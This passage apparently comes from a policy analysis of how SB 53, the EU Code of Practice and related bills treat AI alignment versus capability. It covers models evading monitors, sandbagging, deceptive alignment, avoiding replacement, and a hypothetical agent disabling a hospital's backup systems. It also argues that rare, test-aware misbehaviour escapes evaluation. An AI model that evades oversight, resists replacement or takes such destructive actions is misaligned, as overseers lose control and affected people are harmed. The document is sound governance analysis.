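As written, SB 53 lets a company comply without measuring alignment. The law covers models that evade their developer's control, and it requires the company's framework to address models that circumvent oversight during internal use. But the company can address both risks with evidence that its model can't do either. If the model can't get past a simple monitor when told to try, the company has some reason to think it won't do so unprompted.

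This argument stops working once the model is able to get past the monitor. The chance that it succeeds on a given job is then

P(success) = P(attempt) × P(success if it attempts).

Suppose the model would defeat the monitor in 2% of its attempts. A cautious company could assume that the model always tries, which gives a chance of 2 in 100 per job. If the company has good evidence that the model tries in only one job in 10,000, the chance falls to 2 in a million. The first estimate doesn't require measuring alignment, but the company would need much better safeguards to call the risk acceptable. The second depends on the model's propensity to try, and a mistake in measuring that could make the estimate wrong by a factor of thousands.

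SB 53 and the Code both permit either method. The Code requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but it accepts qualitative estimates such as "moderate". A signatory could assume in its report that the model will misbehave whenever it can, test the safeguards against that misbehavior, and describe the model's propensities in a separate paragraph.

Two other parts of the Code make this harder to sustain. Evaluators must minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for example by sandbagging. They may train the model further until it shows what it can do, so they still don't have to measure how often it holds back. More important, evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary links to the forefront of research and governance. The duty can therefore grow without anyone amending the text. If good laboratories routinely test for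 misaligned behaviour before a release, a signatory that skips those tests will struggle to claim it meets this standard.

The FRONTIER Act might require more than the Code does, although it never uses the word "propensity". Its licensed assessors would decide whether the expected benefits of a very large developer's model outweigh its catastrophic risks, considering the probability and size of both. If a model can escape control, the probability of a catastrophe depends partly on whether it will try. An assessor could assume that it will, but few very capable models would then pass, so developers would have a strong reason to supply evidence about their models' tendencies.

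Under that test, two models could behave identically and be equally likely to cause a disaster, yet the one with more commercial and scientific value would be allowed more risk. The bill also requires the Commerce Department to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. Officials could use those requirements to demand propensity tests, and the regulation would then affect what developers must do more than the statute's wording does.

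### What four developers measured in 2025

The safety policies that developers published in 2025 help show whether the legal text or the test came first. The Code came out in July 2025, and SB 53 became law that September. The companies may have revised these policies since, so the thresholds below may not be current.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set thresholds for capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It listed sandbagging and undermining safeguards separately, as areas that needed more research. These two are close to what lawmakers mean by deception and loss of control, so OpenAI had identified the problem but had not set a threshold for it.

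Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 addressed deceptive alignment through a capability it called instrumental reasoning. The concern was that a model might understand its situation well enough, and act stealthily enough, to undermine human control. Google DeepMind researchers built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. A model that fails them is probably incapable of serious scheming, but a model may pass and still not be inclined to scheme. The tests therefore measure ability instead of misalignment, and SB 53 later made the same substitution in its wording on thresholds.

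Anthropic came closest to measuring alignment. In May 2025 it published an alignment assessment alongside its Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 models, covering behaviors including hidden goals, deception and attempts to avoid replacement. Its Responsible Scaling Policy at the time still based its main thresholds on capabilities, so the company was studying propensities in detail without requiring a particular score for release.

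Elon Musk's xAI set a numerical threshold for loss of control. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 treated a model as acceptable for release if it was dishonest less than half the time on an honesty benchmark called MASK. The benchmark takes a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief, then tests whether the model contradicts that belief in a situation that encourages it to. MASK therefore measures a propensity, and it separates lying from ignorance better than an accuracy test would.

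The honesty test is a poor measure of loss of control, because an honest model can still refuse to shut down. A model might also lie in the test because its instructions push it to. That model is dishonest but arguably obedient, and obedience is closer to the Code's idea of people being able to "reliably direct" a model. The threshold was also lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of the cases would have passed.

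OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published their methods before the Code was final, so they were not responding to its final wording. Drafts were already circulating, though, so the influence could have run both ways. xAI's threshold appeared the month after the Code, which requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers. xAI had signed the safety chapter, and the timing makes it plausible that the Code influenced the threshold, but the Code's wording would have led more naturally to a capability tier than to an honesty score.

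### What would show that wording mattered

The best evidence would be a case where drafters changed an alignment term, the politics stayed much the same, and developers' duties changed as a result. It would also be good evidence if a developer added a test and cited the legal text as its reason.

The deception clause in SB 53 comes closest to the first. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that this clause decides whether an event that comes before any harm is reportable. Without it, the law would never require a company to report a near miss, so an idea from alignment research created a new duty.

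The clause formally determines what developers must report, but it has had little effect on reporting so far, since California decided that even the attack on Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold.

California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions, and all three leave "loss of control" undefined. Yet New York and Illinois set a 72-hour reporting deadline, which is much shorter than California's. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) confirms the deadline for Illinois. Only Illinois requires audits. The shared definitions can't explain these differences, but they could explain some of what the laws have in common, so this rough comparison doesn't rule out that the wording affected what developers must do.

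The requirements for developers in New York's RAISE Act also changed substantially, but none of the changes depended on the meaning of a technical term. The version that passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. The final act repealed that version and replaced it with one based on disclosure. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that negotiators also dropped the third-party audits found in earlier drafts and lowered the fines, but kept the 72-hour deadline.

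The FRONTIER Act could provide another test. It omits the state laws' wording on models circumventing oversight but keeps the regular summaries of internal-use assessments. If Congress passed it and companies stopped assessing that risk, the omission would be the obvious explanation. The public might never find out, because the summaries are confidential. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) also warns that outsiders may struggle to verify such reports' contents.

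Secrecy also limits the evidence in Europe. A signatory might well tell the AI Office in its report that it added a propensity test because of the Code, but it need only publish a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. CSET (2025) criticised this limit when the Code came out. The lack of a well-known public example is therefore weak evidence that the Code had no effect.

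The European requirement most likely to have changed what developers must do is the duty to explain how they intend their models to behave. It was detailed enough for the research group GovAI to publish a policy brief in March 2026 on what it requires, which is listed as related work on GovAI's page for *Trust but Verify* (2026). But the Code says that such a document is "often known as a 'model specification'", so the drafters were adopting a practice that already had a name. The Code created a new task for companies that had never written such a document, but for the rest it mostly allowed a regulator to hold them to one that had been voluntary.

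### Other explanations for the duties

#### Capabilities are easier to measure

Showing that a model rarely does something takes far more testing than showing that it can, which takes only one success. If a model disables its monitor in one job out of 10,000, an evaluator who runs 1,000 realistic jobs has about a 90% chance of never seeing it happen. The evaluator would need about 30,000 jobs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and a model that recognises tests might behave well in all of them. At the same rate, a company whose customers run a million jobs a week would see about 100 cases a week.

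The Code's drafters evidently had measurement in mind, because the same list that bases risk tiers on capabilities also requires the tiers to be measurable. In California, Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 called for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025). This concern with measurement is probably the best explanation for the emphasis on capabilities, but it doesn't explain why the Code mentions propensities at all. The drafters' background seems more relevant to that question.

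#### Industry lobbied

According to Lawfare, SB 1047 would have required third-party audits and a means of shutting models down, and would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm. SB 53 contains none of these provisions. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch". Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry.

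Lobbying explains the missing duties well but the vocabulary less convincingly, because a company that wanted weaker rules had more to gain from removing an audit than from replacing "propensity" with "capability". Lobbying also didn't always work. Illinois adopted audits a year after California dropped them, and the Illinois House vote was 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

#### Legislators wanted evidence first

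After his veto, Newsom convened experts who proposed an approach they called "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The fullest account of how it should work is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. It describes an "evidence dilemma": a government that regulates AI too early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by having companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the companies' claims.

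SB 53 relies on disclosure and leaves the choice of tests to developers because writing an alignment test into a statute would be a mistake if nobody yet knows which tests are any good. The American Enterprise Institute similarly argues that mandated transparency suits a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

The Carnegie report's account of the law's purpose deserves some weight because one of the report's writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the California expert group. For the same reason, the report is less useful as an independent judgement of whether the approach works. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and must make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

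The explanation doesn't fit that second point well, because SB 53's injury requirement keeps most near misses out of the reports. Lobbying better explains why the law has that requirement.

Americans for Responsible Innovation objects more broadly that SB 53 has no systematic way of verifying that companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. On this view, California left most of the verification for later. Illinois's audits answer part of the complaint, since an auditor can check whether a company kept its commitments but not whether those commitments were good.

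#### Companies already did much of this

SB 53's opening findings state that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice. Legislators objected that not all companies reported consistently or in enough detail. The findings are unusually direct evidence that the law started from existing practice. That starting point also helps explain the law's capability thresholds, which were already in the companies' policies.

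Such frameworks have since become the usual model for regulation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus around requiring companies to adopt and publish them, and mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the three states' laws. What developers chose to measure in the early 2020s may therefore have shaped their legal duties more than any legislator's definition did.

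The explanation fits the Code less well. In July 2025, CSET judged that the Code's measures went well beyond current practice, and reported that almost no companies had defined what level of risk they would accept. It also cited a review in which fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. If that is right, the Code required some companies to do new work even on capabilities, apart from anything it required on propensities. The new work came mainly from ordinary words such as "measurable", "before" and "acceptable".

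### A duty of care in the Senate

A draft that senators were negotiating in September 2026 uses even less of the technical vocabulary. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the draft's terms, which Reuters learned from two Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

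Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led the talks. No text was public in mid-September, and the negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have. They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests, which no definition of alignment could settle. Cruz said the talks were about catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, and did not mention loss of control.

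A duty of care could nevertheless require alignment tests. Courts usually decide what care a company owes by asking what a reasonable company would have done, and they look at industry practice to decide that. Suppose an AI agent disables a hospital's backup systems while trying to finish a routine job. If its developer had never tested for such behaviour and its main competitors all had, a judge might find the developer careless, even though the statute did not mention misalignment or propensities. The developer could not defend itself by showing that its model had stayed below every capability threshold in its own framework, unless Congress made compliance with a framework a defence.

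That would make expert testimony about good testing practice more important than the statutory definitions. Companies would also be less certain in advance about which tests they needed to run. Greater certainty on this point is the main advantage of the Code's longer and more technical list.
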